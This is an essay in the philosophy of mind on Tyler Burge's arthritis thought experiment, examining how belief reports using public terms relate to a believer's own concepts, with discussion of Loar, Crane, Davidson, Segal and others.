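# Reporting a belief in public terms, and finding out which concept the believer has

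## The arthritis patient and two ways to report his belief

Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the mental* (1979) describes a man who has had arthritis for years and tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. Arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so it cannot be in his thigh, but the man evidently does not know this. Philosophers have since used the case to discuss how one person can report what another believes. Most people would say "he believes that he has arthritis in his thigh". They would be using a word with a public meaning to describe the thought of someone who understands the word differently. Philosophers disagree about whether the sentence is true and, if it is not, what the man is thinking.

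A belief report names a believer and gives what he believes in a that-clause, as in "Galileo believes that the earth moves", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*. The belief is true if the earth moves, but the report is true if Galileo has the belief, even if the belief is false. An English speaker can report the belief in English even if Galileo expressed it in Italian, because the that-clause has to give what he believes but not his exact words. People routinely use such reports to predict what others will do. For example, if Jay wants to avoid Sally and believes that she will be at the party, he will probably stay at home.

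A concept here is the part of a thought that a single word in the report should capture. In the report about Galileo, "moves" should capture his concept of moving. In the report about the patient, the problem is with the word "arthritis".

### The thought experiment

Burge's argument has three steps. The first describes a rational, intelligent man who is generally competent in English and has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He thinks, correctly, that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiffening joints are a symptom of it, and that it is better to have than liver cancer. He also thinks that he has developed it in his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is specifically an inflammation of joints. The man could have learned this from any dictionary. He is surprised, gives up his view, and asks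 what might be wrong with his thigh.

Burge's patient is wrong about something that defines arthritis, yet Burge still credits him with thoughts about arthritis. Incomplete understanding means having thoughts that contain a concept while being ignorant of, or mistaken about, something that defines it. Someone who takes a sprained ankle for arthritis, by contrast, is wrong about an ankle and may know perfectly well what arthritis is. The philosopher Åsa Wikforss, in *Social Externalism and Non-Empirical Errors*, points out that Burge's argument depends heavily on the patient's mistake being about what defines the disease, and quotes his own admission that "an ordinary empirical error appears not to be sufficient". If two communities merely held different theories about where the same disease can occur, their word for it could mean the same in both, and the next two steps would establish nothing.

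In the second step, Burge asks his readers to imagine the man's life again with only the people around him changed. From his birth until he reports his fear, everything that happens in his body and to it stays the same. He has the same diseases, makes the same movements, feels the same pains, and hears and speaks the same words at the same times. In both versions he picks up "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading, never hears anything for or against applying it to a thigh, and becomes disposed to agree to the sentence "Arthritis can occur in the thigh". But in the imagined community, doctors, dictionary-makers and informed laymen use "arthritis" for arthritis and for various other rheumatoid ailments, so applying the word to his thigh is standard use there rather than a mistake. They may have no separate word for the joint disease, or one that laymen seldom use.

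In the third step, Burge judges that the man in that imagined community lacks some, and probably all, of the beliefs that English speakers report with the word "arthritis". He does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, that he has had arthritis for years, or that his father had it. Burge argues that it is hard to see how the man could have acquired the notion of arthritis, since the word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis in his community and no other word he knows does either.

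Burge supports this judgement with a point about extension, the set of things to which a word or concept applies. The extension of "rabbit", an example from Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), is the set of rabbits. Two expressions can have the same extension and still differ in meaning. For example, if every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to the same animals. But "arthritis" does not even have the same extension in the two communities, because it applies to no ailments of the thigh in English and to some in the imagined community. Burge concludes that an English speaker who reported the man's belief there with the word "arthritis" would attribute to him a belief he does not have.

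Together, the steps give two versions of a man who are alike in body, behaviour and private experience but differ in what they believe. Burge notes that the man could have dropped dead on first voicing his fear, so nothing he does afterwards can account for the difference. It has to come from how other people use the word. Social externalism is the view that what a person thinks depends partly on how others in the community use words. Burge later gave the argument a general form that also covers concepts such as water and sofa. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* sets out this version. A person can think about a kind of thing without knowing everything about its nature. But in surroundings where his mistakes about it would be true, he could not be thinking about that kind of thing at all unless he had some other way of acquiring the concept.

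Putnam's concept of an elm was the same as his concept of a beech, yet his word "elm" applied to elms and his word "beech" to beeches. Putnam (1973) explained such cases by a division of linguistic labour, in which only some speakers can recognise what a word applies to, and the others can use the word because they cooperate with those speakers. Burge later extended the point from words to thoughts. Putnam had imagined a distant planet where people use the word "water" for a different liquid, and he described a speaker there and his counterpart on Earth as exactly alike in their thoughts. Burge rejects that description in *Other Bodies* (1982). On Burge's view, the speaker on Earth hopes that there is some water nearby, while his counterpart hopes for something else, for which Burge coins the word "twater".

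Burge's claim depends on how he reads the word in the that-clause. In a de dicto report, the speaker chooses words to capture how the believer thinks of the matter. Burge's example is "Al believes that many masts are made of aluminum". Replacing "aluminum" with "the thirteenth element in the periodic table" may make a true report false, because Al may know no chemistry, even though both expressions refer to the same metal. In a de re report, the speaker says which thing the belief is about, and may use words the believer would not accept. "Of the disease in chapter nine of the doctor's textbook, the patient believes that it has reached his thigh" can be true even if the patient has never heard of the textbook.

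Few people dispute that de re beliefs depend on the believer's surroundings. Suppose Alfred correctly believes of a certain apple that it is wholesome. If someone had replaced it with an apple that looked the same but was rotten inside, he would have been wrong, even though nothing in him would have been different. Burge thinks this tells us very little about minds, since Alfred would have thought the same thing about either apple. Burge makes the bolder claim that the de dicto report of the arthritis patient's belief has to change between the two communities, even though the patient stays the same.

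### Two reports of one belief

In the actual community, before the doctor replies, someone who wants to report the patient's belief de dicto has at least two sentences to choose from.

One report, Burge's, is "he believes that he has arthritis in his thigh". The speaker credits the patient with the public concept, which is the one that "arthritis" expresses in his community's language, as standard use and dictionaries fix it.

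The other report is "he believes that he has tharthritis in his thigh". Tharthritis is an invented word for a wider condition that covers arthritis and similar ailments outside the joints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* uses it for what people in the imagined community call "arthritis", and in that community it stands for a public concept. In the actual community nobody has a word for tharthritis, so a speaker who uses it to report the patient's belief credits him with an own concept, one that depends on how he himself understands and applies the word "arthritis", whatever others mean by it. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Tim Crane reports the belief this way in both communities, on the ground that the patient's dispositions are exactly the same in both.

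Suppose the ailment in the thigh is rheumatoid, of the kind that people in the imagined community would call "arthritis". Then the patient's belief was false on the arthritis report and true on the tharthritis report. Wikforss describes the choice as one between saying that the patient has his community's concept and is mistaken, and saying that he has his own concept and is right.

The supposition about the ailment is needed because Burge says only that it seems to produce pains or other symptoms roughly like those in the man's hands and ankles. If the man had merely pulled a muscle, his belief would be false on either report, but for different reasons. If the report uses "arthritis", the belief is false whatever is wrong with the thigh, and a dictionary is enough to show this, but if it uses "tharthritis", somebody has to examine the leg. His more general belief, that the disease can occur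 in a thigh, is false of arthritis and true of tharthritis, and no examination is needed to establish either. He is right about his wrists and ankles on both reports, since both concepts cover inflamed joints. A patient who never had trouble outside his joints might never give anyone reason to ask which concept he had.

The choice of report also affects how we describe the visit to the doctor. On the arthritis report, the patient held a false belief about his disease and dropped it. On the tharthritis report, his belief about his thigh was true but he expressed it with the wrong word, and he needed the doctor to teach him what "arthritis" means in English.

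Both sides agree that doctor and patient have different conceptions. A person's conception is what he or she believes about the things a concept applies to, and two people can share a concept while their conceptions differ. A child and a vet may both have the concept of a dog, for example, although the vet knows much more about dogs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the same distinction, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan. It uses "concept" for the mental representation that refers to something, and "conceptions" for the information a thinker uses in categorising and reasoning about it. The doctor believes that arthritis is confined to the joints and the patient believes that it is not. Someone who gives the arthritis report takes this to be only a difference in conception, much like that between the child and the vet, while someone who gives the tharthritis report thinks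 that doctor and patient also use the same word for different concepts.

The patient may also defer to his doctor in two ways. Semantic deference is using a word to mean whatever certain other speakers mean by it, as a city-dweller does who cannot tell an elm from a beech and means by "elm" whatever botanists mean. Epistemic deference is believing what better-informed people say about a subject, as the city-dweller does when he takes a botanist's word that a fungus is killing the elms. He could doubt her about the fungus and still mean by "elm" what she means, and a man who uses a word in a private sense may still trust an expert on every matter of fact. When Burge's patient accepts his doctor's correction, he may be deferring in either way or both, which is one reason philosophers disagree about what his reply proves.

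The case raises three questions, and answering one does not necessarily answer the others. The first is which report is true. A man can have two beliefs about his thigh, so the arthritis report and the tharthritis report do not directly contradict each other. One could accept both, or say that neither describes his belief quite correctly.

People can agree on how to report the patient's belief and still disagree about what makes the report true. Burge gives the arthritis report and holds that the community's usage helps determine what the man thinks. Wikforss argues that an opponent of social externalism can give the same report on other grounds. On this view, the patient has the standard concept because he mostly uses the word correctly, in a great many true judgements, and not because he relies on experts.

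In Burge's thought experiment, the man behaves in exactly the same way in both communities until the doctor answers him. An observer who watched only the man up to that point, and never learned how his neighbours use the word, could not tell which community he lived in. If the neighbours' usage fixes his concept, the observer has to learn how they use the word. If the man's own understanding fixes it instead, the observer has to find out how he would apply the word to cases he has not yet met, and what he would say if someone told him he was wrong.

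## The view that the public term states the belief literally

Burge holds that the sentence "he believes that he has arthritis in his thigh" is literally true of the patient, and that "arthritis" has its ordinary meaning there. His evidence is largely that people talk this way. The patient's wife might tell a friend that he thinks his arthritis has spread to his thigh, and the friend would take this literally, even if both knew that arthritis occurs only in joints. Burge thinks philosophers should read such reports literally unless they have a good reason not to, and much of his 1979 paper discusses the reasons they might offer.

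### The argument in premises

Burge presents his case as a story, and Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, stresses that he did not mean it as a deductive proof. A reader can accept the story and still describe the man in the imagined community differently, though Sawyer thinks that anyone who does so will have to reinterpret a great deal of what people say. Numbered premises make it easier to see where opponents disagree:

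1. People who know what arthritis is report the patient's belief with the word "arthritis", and they intend the report de dicto.
2. People often understand a word incompletely, and others can still use it to report their beliefs truly.
3. So the patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh.
4. In the imagined community, "arthritis" has a different extension, and the man there knows no other word for arthritis.
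5. So the man there does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh.
6. If true de dicto reports of two beliefs need words with different extensions, the beliefs are different.
7. The man's body, behaviour and experience are the same in both communities until the doctor answers him.
8. So what a person believes depends partly on how other people use words.

Because the story is his own, Burge can stipulate how each community uses the word and that the man stays the same. Opponents usually deny that the report in the actual community is literally true. They can also accept both reports but deny that different reports must describe different beliefs. Michael McKinsey takes this second approach in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, and thinks the argument falls far short of showing what people on either side have claimed it shows. Burge spends little time on the step from different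 reports to different beliefs. He remarks that philosophers ordinarily take a difference in content, especially one that involves a difference in extension, to be a difference in mental states.

Burge spends far more time on incomplete understanding. Mohan Matthen, who reviewed Burge's collected essays for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains why Burge needed some thirty pages for a claim that now sounds mild. Many philosophers of science at the time thought that having a concept meant knowing the necessary and sufficient conditions for applying it, so an important change in theory would change the concept. Physicists define mass differently in relativity theory and in classical mechanics. If this gave them two concepts of mass, Einstein's theory would not formally contradict Newton's. Paul Feyerabend and others concluded that scientists do not even have rational grounds for choosing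 between theories. Similarly, if the patient and his doctor had different concepts because they disagreed about where arthritis can occur, the doctor would not be contradicting the patient by telling him he was wrong.

According to Greenberg's *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought* (2007), Burge has convinced most philosophers that someone can have a thought involving a concept without having mastered it.

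Burge also thinks such cases are common. For example, a client may believe that a contract has to be in writing, or a shopper may think that a wide armchair is a kind of sofa. Other people still say that the client believes he signed a contract last week, and nobody withdraws that report after his lawyer explains that a spoken agreement can be a contract too.

The story also works in reverse. Burge imagines a patient who understands "arthritis" correctly and believes, also correctly, that it occurs only in joints. He places the same man in a community whose doctors use the word more widely. If a doctor there told him that he also had "arthritis" in his thigh, he would be surprised but would accept the correction. Burge says that the concept the man shares with this doctor is not the concept of arthritis. If he is right, even someone who makes no mistake about a word has thoughts that depend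 on how his neighbours use it, because the argument requires incomplete understanding in only one of the two communities.

### Four other readings of the report

An opponent can try to explain the report away by saying that the patient really believes something else. Burge considers four such proposals and agrees that the patient may well have some of these other beliefs. But to block the argument, an opponent has to show that the patient lacks the belief about arthritis. Any such proposal also has to work for the patient's ordinary true beliefs, such as his belief that his arthritis hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles.

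One proposal is that the patient's belief is only de re. Something is wrong with his thigh, and he believes of that ailment, whatever it is, that it is in his thigh. Burge agrees that the patient probably believes this. But a speaker who reports that the patient thinks he has arthritis also tells us how the patient thinks of the ailment, and a de re report leaves that out. The patient takes the ailment to be the same disease he already has in his wrists, which is why it frightens him. So some de dicto report of his belief must be true, but Burge's reply does not yet show that this report should use the word "arthritis".

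Another proposal, which Burge traces to Descartes, is that somebody who only half understands a word has no definite thought when he uses it. Burge accepts that this may be true of extremely confused people. But a young man who is hazy about mortgages can wonder whether his father has two of them, and know that his uncle has paid his off. People report these thoughts without hesitating and agree on how to check whether they are true. The patient and his doctor also agree on how to check what the patient said. Burge suspects that people call the thought indefinite only because they already assume that nobody can think with a concept he does not fully understand.

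This reply is good evidence that the patient's sentence has a definite meaning in English, but weaker evidence about what he was thinking before he spoke. If he assumed that his words meant the same as his doctor's, he would probably accept the doctor's way of checking them whatever he had in mind.

The patient's mistake might also be purely about language, a false belief that the word "arthritis" applies to what is wrong with his thigh. Burge agrees that he probably does believe this, but objects to replacing his beliefs about arthritis with beliefs about a word. A lawyer and his client may both wish that the client had read the small print before signing the contract. Even if the client has odd ideas about contracts, they share this wish, and it is about what he signed. Someone who knows no English can likewise share the patient's belief that many old people have arthritis. If the patient's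 belief were really about an English word, they could not share it, and we would need separate explanations for things they do for the same reason.

Burge also points to how the patient reasons. A man who wakes up and thinks that his arthritis is especially painful this morning is normally thinking about his knee. If told that he had been thinking about what "arthritis" applies to, he might well say that he was not interested in labels. Burge presumes that people are thinking about things and not words unless there is evidence otherwise, because thinking about words takes a kind of self-consciousness that people developed rather late in history. This seems a strong reply to anyone who interprets all of the patient's thoughts about arthritis as thoughts about a word. But an opponent could interpret only the patient's mistaken belief this way and say that his other beliefs contain a concept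 of his own.

That concept would be tharthritis. Burge replies first that we do not normally look for a new concept when we find that someone has misunderstood a word. We say that the lawyer and the client agree that the client signed a contract but disagree about whether a spoken agreement would have been one. We treat the difference in how they understand contracts as a difference in conception.

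Burge also finds it hard to say what tharthritis would be, such as whether it would cover any trouble in the thigh that the patient felt like calling "arthritis", or ailments in other places. We can settle such questions about "arthritis" by consulting doctors and dictionaries, but Burge thinks the invented word has no recognised standards. He also thinks we learn nothing new about the patient by using it. We can already say that the patient believes arthritis can occur outside the joints, and keep this in mind when we predict what else he will conclude.

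Despite these objections, the patient may have a concept of his own that English has no good word for. Burge allows that a person may sort things in a settled way without having a word for the category, and that someone who takes armchairs for sofas may be doing this, as may some animals. He denies only that having such a concept would prevent the person from also having the public one.

The patient's fear gives Burge a better argument against the tharthritis report. Suppose again that the ailment in the thigh is rheumatoid. If the patient was afraid that he had tharthritis there, then his fear has come true. Yet we would expect him to be relieved when the doctor tells him that his arthritis has not spread. Someone who prefers the tharthritis report can explain the relief only by crediting the patient with complicated reasoning. He would have to think that his tharthritis did spread to his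 thigh, that tharthritis has turned out not to be a single disease, and that its spread is therefore less worrying than he had thought. Burge says that patients rarely if ever show signs of reasoning like this. Usually they just admit that they were wrong.

Halvor Nordby has also defended Burge against philosophers who would attribute a different concept to the patient, one that fits his use of the word, so that his belief comes out true. The same could be done for almost anyone who makes a mistake. A schoolboy who thinks that whales are fish would be right about some wider class that contains both fish and whales, but a teacher would still mark his answer wrong. Sawyer adds that reinterpretation makes psychological generalisations less general. For instance, people who believe that they have arthritis, including many with strange ideas about the disease, probably tend to see a doctor about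 it. If each of them had a different concept, we could not state this generalisation for all of them at once.

### The man who drinks "orangutans"

Burge does not think we can always report people's beliefs in their own words. Slips of the tongue and malapropisms are obvious exceptions. He also imagines a generally competent and reasonable speaker who thinks "orangutan" applies to a fruit drink. Burge says we would be reluctant to report that this man thinks he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast for the last few weeks, and that the report would certainly be misleading. When somebody misunderstands a word this completely, it often seems wrong to use it literally in reporting what he thinks.

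The patient's misunderstanding is only partial, but Burge does not say how much a person can misunderstand before the literal report fails. He is unsure even about the man with the fruit drink. Burge thinks it may be literally true to say, when describing the man's mistake, that the man believes an orangutan is a kind of fruit drink. If so, the man has the concept of an orangutan, and the report about his breakfast may be bad only because it would mislead listeners. If not, someone can understand a word so badly that he lacks the public concept. Burge does not choose between these possibilities, so he gives a verdict on each speaker without a principle that separates them.

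One possible principle draws on Sawyer's paper, which ties a person's grasp of a concept to his ability to apply it correctly. She says that someone who applies "sofa" to overstuffed armchairs as well as sofas has an incomplete grasp of the concept. The patient is similar, since he is right about his wrists and ankles, whereas the other man doesn't apply "orangutan" to any apes. But the principle has trouble with Putnam, who had beliefs about elms even though he could not tell an elm from a beech.

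Perhaps a person only has to know roughly what sort of thing the word applies to. Putnam knew that elms are trees and the patient knows that arthritis is a disease, but the man with the fruit drink does not know that orangutans are animals. This fits all three cases, though we would still have to decide how rough that knowledge can be. Suppose a man knows only that arthritis is a disease and guesses that it affects the stomach. It is not obvious that he believes he has arthritis whenever his stomach aches.

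In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Matthen gives another condition when he explains how Burge would answer his critics. On this account, we find the proposition that best explains the believer's state of mind and report it with a sentence that expresses it, provided that the sentence "does not positively violate the speaker's commitments". This excludes the report about the breakfast, because the man would deny that he drinks apes. But the patient would presumably also deny that he has an inflamed joint in a part of his thigh where there is no joint. If we can replace "arthritis" with its definition before we check his commitments, the condition excludes the report of his belief too.

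Burge's argument does not need a principle, because one clear case of someone who has a concept he incompletely understands is enough. But his verdicts on the patient and the orangutan speaker give little help in judging someone whose mistakes are worse than the patient's but less serious than the orangutan speaker's.

### Whether the argument needs a conceptual error

In *Social Externalism and Conceptual Errors* (2001), Wikforss tries to credit the patient with the public concept without accepting social externalism. According to Sawyer, individualists, who think that a person's beliefs depend only on that person, had two standard replies to Burge. One was to accept his conclusion about ordinary beliefs and look for a further kind of content that depends only on the individual but does not settle what would make a thought true. The other was to reinterpret the reports and give speakers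 concepts of their own. Wikforss dislikes both, because the first gives up on reference and the second leaves people without shared concepts.

Wikforss bases her alternative on Burge's own later view that even the statements with which the most competent speakers explain a word can be false, because those speakers can be wrong about the things they describe. She applies this to the statement that arthritis afflicts only the joints. If it could be false, then a patient who rejects it may understand the concept completely and hold an unusual theory about the disease. Likewise, the imagined community could have a different theory about the same disease. It could even be our own community in the future, after doctors had discovered that arthritis can afflict the ligaments. On this account, the man has the same concept in both communities, and his neighbours' use of the word makes no difference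 to it.

Sawyer replies that Wikforss confuses the position of the people in the story with that of the philosopher telling it. The patient's friends may be unable to tell whether he has a false belief or they have a false theory. But Burge stipulates that "arthritis" correctly applies only to ailments of the joints, so his readers know that the patient's belief is false. Sawyer thinks that real cases like this surely occur sometimes, and that one is enough for the argument.

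Matthen's description of the word "arthritis" supports her. According to Matthen, the word covers an odd assortment of diseases that have only symptoms in common and are grouped by an explicit definition. If doctors began to apply the word to ligaments, they would probably be changing the definition, since the diseases have no common nature to discover. Water does have a nature that chemists can investigate, so they could discover that some liquid is water although nobody had thought so. Wikforss's suggestion about the future would therefore be more convincing for a word like "water".

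Sawyer also argues that social externalism does not need misunderstanding. Burge later imagined a man who understands the word "sofa" but doubts that sofas are furniture for sitting on, and a counterpart who has similar doubts and is right, because the objects around him are works of art or religious artefacts. Burge concludes that the two men have different beliefs, and this difference does not depend on either man misunderstanding the word. Sawyer explains this by saying that what a concept refers to helps determine which concept it is, and thinks cases of misunderstanding are only one way to show this. Wikforss replied in 2004 that Sawyer had not shown that social externalism can do without incomplete understanding. Sakai, in *Incomplete Understanding Without Analyticity*, also takes the thought experiments to rely on incomplete understanding, as opposed to linguistic error or non-standard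 theorising.

The sofa case may be a good argument for some kind of externalism, but the two men in it live among different objects. Sawyer acknowledges that someone might doubt whether it supports social externalism, and says that "broad physical externalism" may be the more accurate name. Burge gives the physical environment the larger role. Burge and Muñoz-Suárez (2014), in *Interview With Tyler Burge*, describe many kinds of mental state as depending on a creature's relations to "the physical, or in some cases social, environment". In the patient's case, nothing physical could make his beliefs differ between the two communities. His neighbours' use of the word can change what he believes only if he can share their concept, in at least one of the communities, while understanding it incompletely.

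## The view that the report hides the person's own concept

Burge infers what the patient thinks from what people truly say about him. Brian Loar, in *Social Content and Psychological Content* (1988), agrees with Burge that "he believes that he has arthritis in his thigh" is literally true of the patient and would be false of him in the imagined community, but rejects the inference. He thinks that one report can be true of two people with different concepts, and that a person can keep the same concept while the correct report of his belief changes.

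Loar calls what a person thinks, as the person conceives it, psychological content. Davies (2009), in *Narrow content in the philosophy of mind*, explains that Loar means whatever distinguishes one belief from another when we ordinarily explain why people act as they do. The that-clause gives the belief's social content. In the later paper *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, Loar says that when we try to understand someone, we want to know how her thoughts represent things to her as well as what they represent.

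### One that-clause for two beliefs

Loar starts from a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke published in 1979. Pierre lives in France, hears about a city called "Londres", and says "Londres est jolie". Later he visits London without realising it is the same city, sees only a shabby part, and says "London is not pretty". In English we seem to have to report both that he believes London is pretty and that he believes London is not pretty, although he has made no logical mistake.

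Loar changes the visit so that Pierre sees an attractive part of the city and says "London is pretty". An English speaker would now report both of his beliefs as the belief that London is pretty. But Pierre still has two beliefs. He may think, for example, that Buckingham Palace is in Londres and not in London. If he heard that Londres had become ugly, he would give up one belief and keep the other.

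Another of Loar's characters, Paul, makes the same kind of mistake about a general term. Paul speaks English but has learned to call cats "chats", the French word for them, and he can recognise them. He also learns about animals called "cats" without realising that they are the same animals. He believes that all chats have tails and that all cats have tails, and we would report each belief by saying that Paul believes all cats have tails. If he came across a chat without a tail, he would give up the first belief but keep the second.

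According to Davies, Loar wants to refute the principle that if two true de dicto reports use the same general term and do not otherwise differ, the beliefs they report have the same psychological content. Loar thinks Burge relies on this principle, and Paul is a counterexample to it.

Loar then makes the example more like Burge's. Paul thinks he has an ailment called "arthrite" in his thigh and ankles. He is also a hypochondriac, and thinks he has a second ailment, "arthritis", in his ankles. Each belief makes it true to say that he believes he has arthritis in his ankles, but he could give up the second and keep the first without contradicting himself. Loar compares this with Burge's patient and doctor, who both believe that the patient has arthritis in his ankles. The same report is true of both, but this does not show that they think of the disease in the same way.

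### Two that-clauses for one belief

Loar also rejects the converse principle, that different de dicto reports describe beliefs with different psychological contents. The correct report of the patient's belief uses "arthritis" in one community and "tharthritis" in the other. But if someone gives him an ointment and tells him to rub it wherever he has "arthritis", he will rub it on his thigh in both communities, for what seems to him the same reason. Loar concludes that the belief has the same psychological content in both communities and that only its social content differs.

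This is less convincing than the argument about Paul. Paul can keep one of his beliefs and drop the other, which is good evidence that he has two, whether or not one accepts Burge's view. But Burge stipulated that the man behaves identically in the two communities. Burge and Loar disagree about whether identical behaviour is enough for the same belief, and the answer depends partly on whether psychologists need a person's own concept to explain what he does.

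The cases of Paul and Pierre show that when the same belief report is true of two people, we cannot infer that they have the same own concept for each word in it. If Loar is right about the ointment, we also cannot infer that two people's own concepts differ just because a report is true of one and false of the other. But Loar has not shown that the patient and his doctor have different concepts, or that the patient lacks the public one. He thinks there is a loose fit between that-clauses and psychological contents, so a report is still some evidence of how a person thinks. To learn more, we have to find out what else the person believes and what he would do.

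Derk Pereboom, whose criticism Davies discusses, doubts that we can learn much about the patient and the doctor from Paul's case. Paul has both concepts, so we can test whether they differ by asking whether it would be news to him that arthrite is arthritis. Pereboom argues that this test gives the wrong result when applied to two people. Suppose Alfred in England and a counterpart in France have the same beliefs about the disease, each in his own language. Alfred could go to France, learn what his counterpart believes about "arthrite", think for a while that he had two ailments, and then be surprised to learn that they were the same one. The test would then show the two men to have different concepts, even though they have the same beliefs about the disease.

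Davies accepts that "arthritis" and "arthrite" would express different concepts. He says that Alfred might inject cortisone into his shoulder if he thought he had arthritis there, but not if he thought he had arthrite. This view seems unacceptable, because it means that someone who speaks only French could never share a concept of the disease with someone who speaks only English. Pereboom seems right that we need separate evidence about the patient and his doctor.

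Pitt, in *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, objects to the idea that one belief has two contents. His version of Paul thinks some of the animals people call cats are giant salamanders, and that his neighbour keeps one. Paul sees it in her yard and mutters "There's that cat again". His aunt Lydia overhears him and reports that he believes there is a cat in the yard. If Loar is right, her report is true, so Paul believes there is a feline mammal in the yard. But as Paul conceives it, he believes there is a feline amphibian there. Loar therefore gives Paul's one belief two contents that cannot both be true, whereas Pierre has two separate beliefs that he has failed to connect.

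Loar could reply that only psychological contents have to be consistent, since the social content depends on other people's use of the word "cat". But that would make it less clear why the social content should count as something Paul believes. Pitt thinks Loar should have given up social content and said that Lydia's report, though natural, is not literally true.

### A false belief about a word

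Tim Crane and Kent Bach hold that the patient has the same concept, tharthritis, in both the actual and the imagined community, and that he also believes "arthritis" is the word for it. His belief about the word is false in the actual community and true in the imagined one. So his neighbours' use of the word affects whether one of his beliefs is true, but it does not change what he believes.

Burge objected to replacing the patient's beliefs about his disease with beliefs about a word. Crane and Bach can avoid this objection because they say the patient has a belief about his thigh as well as one about the word. But they have to deny that the ordinary report is literally true, and Burge's main evidence that it is literally true is how natural it sounds. Burge describes a past mistake of his own in the same way, saying that he used to believe a fortnight was ten days.

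Pitt tries to show that a report can sound just as natural and still be false. Marge says that you can tell the quality of a diamond by how many faucets it has, and repeats the word when someone questions it. It would be natural, and rather funny, to tell a friend that Marge believes good diamonds have a lot of faucets. But nobody who thought about it would take this literally. Marge was thinking about facets and had a false belief about which word to use. According to Pitt, Burge has also said in conversation that he no longer thinks the literal report is true of the man who thinks "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink.

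Marge's case shows that Burge cannot rely on naturalness alone. But her mistake differs from the patient's, because English has a word for what she was thinking about. If someone suggested "facets", she would presumably say that was what she meant. The doctor has no other word to offer the patient. The patient also wanted to talk about the disease he already had in his wrists, and "arthritis" is the right word for that.

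Donald Davidson gave malapropisms a much larger role in the theory of language. Pietroski (1994), in *A Defense of Derangement*, explains Davidson's account through Mrs Malaprop, who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. Her listeners notice that her words would be absurd on their standard meaning, and the similar sounds help them guess what she means. Davidson holds that "a nice arrangement of epithets" is the literal meaning of what she said. He calls this the first meaning, because a listener has to grasp it before recognising irony or metaphor.

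Davidson distinguishes a listener's prior theory, which describes how he is prepared to interpret a speaker before she speaks, from his passing theory, which describes how he actually interprets what she says. Someone who has just met Mrs Malaprop expects "epitaph" to mean epitaph, and revises this after hearing her. She and her listener understand each other to the extent that they share a passing theory. They could not have learned that theory in advance as a convention of English, because the listener worked it out from her remark. Davidson concluded that there is no such thing as a language, if a language is what many philosophers and linguists have taken it to be.

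Davidson did not think that people can mean whatever they like. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty says "There's glory for you" and claims he meant "there's a nice knockdown argument for you", which Alice had no way of knowing. But when a critic brought up Humpty Dumpty against the philosopher Keith Donnellan, Donnellan pointed out that if he ended his reply with the same words, the critic would understand them. Davidson agreed that the words would then literally mean what Donnellan intended. So a speaker can give a word a new meaning if he can reasonably expect his listener to work it out.

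If we interpret the patient as we interpret Mrs Malaprop, we should ask how he means "arthritis", not how doctors use it. The answer is not obviously tharthritis. He intends the doctor to understand the word in the usual way, and wrongly supposes that he uses it that way himself. The doctor could take him to mean a wider condition, or to mean arthritis and be wrong about where it occurs, and no similar-sounding word helps her decide. Davidson's account therefore gives us a reason not to assume that the dictionary settles what the patient means, but we need another reason to say that he means something different.

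### Two concepts where the doctors have one

Gabriel Segal argues that the patient must have a concept of his own because he has more concepts than his doctors do. In *Social Externalism, Segal and Contradictory Intuitions*, Buckley reconstructs the argument from Segal's 2000 book. Experts know that "arthritis" and "inflammation of the joints" mean the same, so they use both to express one concept. The patient says that he has arthritis in his thigh but would deny that he has an inflammation of the joints there. Since he is rational, he must use the two phrases to express different concepts. But if speakers simply adopted the public concepts that go with their words, he would express only one, as the experts do.

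Segal's argument depends on a principle about when two concepts differ. If a rational person, on reflection, accepts "a is F" and accepts "b is not F", then he has different concepts for "a" and "b". The principle is attractive because we seem to want the logic of a report to match the logic of the belief. If two sentences contradict each other, we should not use them to report two beliefs that are consistent in the believer's mind.

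The arthritis report seems to violate this requirement. If "arthritis" means inflammation of the joints, then "he has arthritis in his thigh" is incoherent, but the patient was not afraid of anything incoherent. Pitt says that Burge's opponents, beginning with Jerry Fodor in 1982, have objected on grounds of charity. We report people's beliefs to make sense of what they do. If mistakes like the patient's are common and we report them all literally, we will keep attributing nonsense to people who are thinking sensibly.

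Burge had already argued in 1978 that we cannot always swap synonyms in a belief report. The patient can believe that he has arthritis in his thigh without believing that he has an inflammation of the joints there, even if the two phrases mean the same. If so, the report does not attribute an explicit contradiction to him. Another version of Segal's argument does not use synonyms. In it, someone thinks that the word "coffee" has two meanings, and accepts the sentence "All coffee comes from exotic countries" in one sense of the word but denies it in the other. By Segal's principle this person has two concepts, although experts have one.

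Buckley replies that Segal begs the question by treating his principle as obvious and the view that speakers take over public concepts as a controversial theory. The philosopher Joseph Owens had used the same conflict to argue for the opposite conclusion. Owens thinks that ordinary practice includes taking a competent speaker at his word, and that a principle like Segal's depends on a theory about the mind that goes back to Descartes. No rational person knowingly accepts a contradiction, but it is a further assumption that he can always discover one by reflecting, and people who accept Burge's story already have a reason to doubt that assumption.

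Buckley's reply seems right, but Owens's argument would beg the question against Segal in the same way. Buckley therefore suggests keeping both principles, applying Segal's to conceptions and the other to concepts. The patient can tell by reflection that his conceptions of arthritis and of inflammation of the joints differ, but he may still express the same public concept by "arthritis" and "inflammation of the joints".

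In another argument, which he repeats in *Cognitive Content and Propositional Attitude Attributions* (2006), Segal imagines that the patient goes to France and learns the word "arthrite" without realising that it translates "arthritis". The patient still says in English that he has arthritis in his thigh, but denies the French translation of that sentence. Segal concludes that the patient has a different concept for each word, though the words have the same public meaning, and calls this argument "almost as irrefragable as an informal argument can get in philosophy". Segal is less confident of his next step, which is that the patient does not mean arthritis by "arthritis", because he means arthritis by "arthrite".

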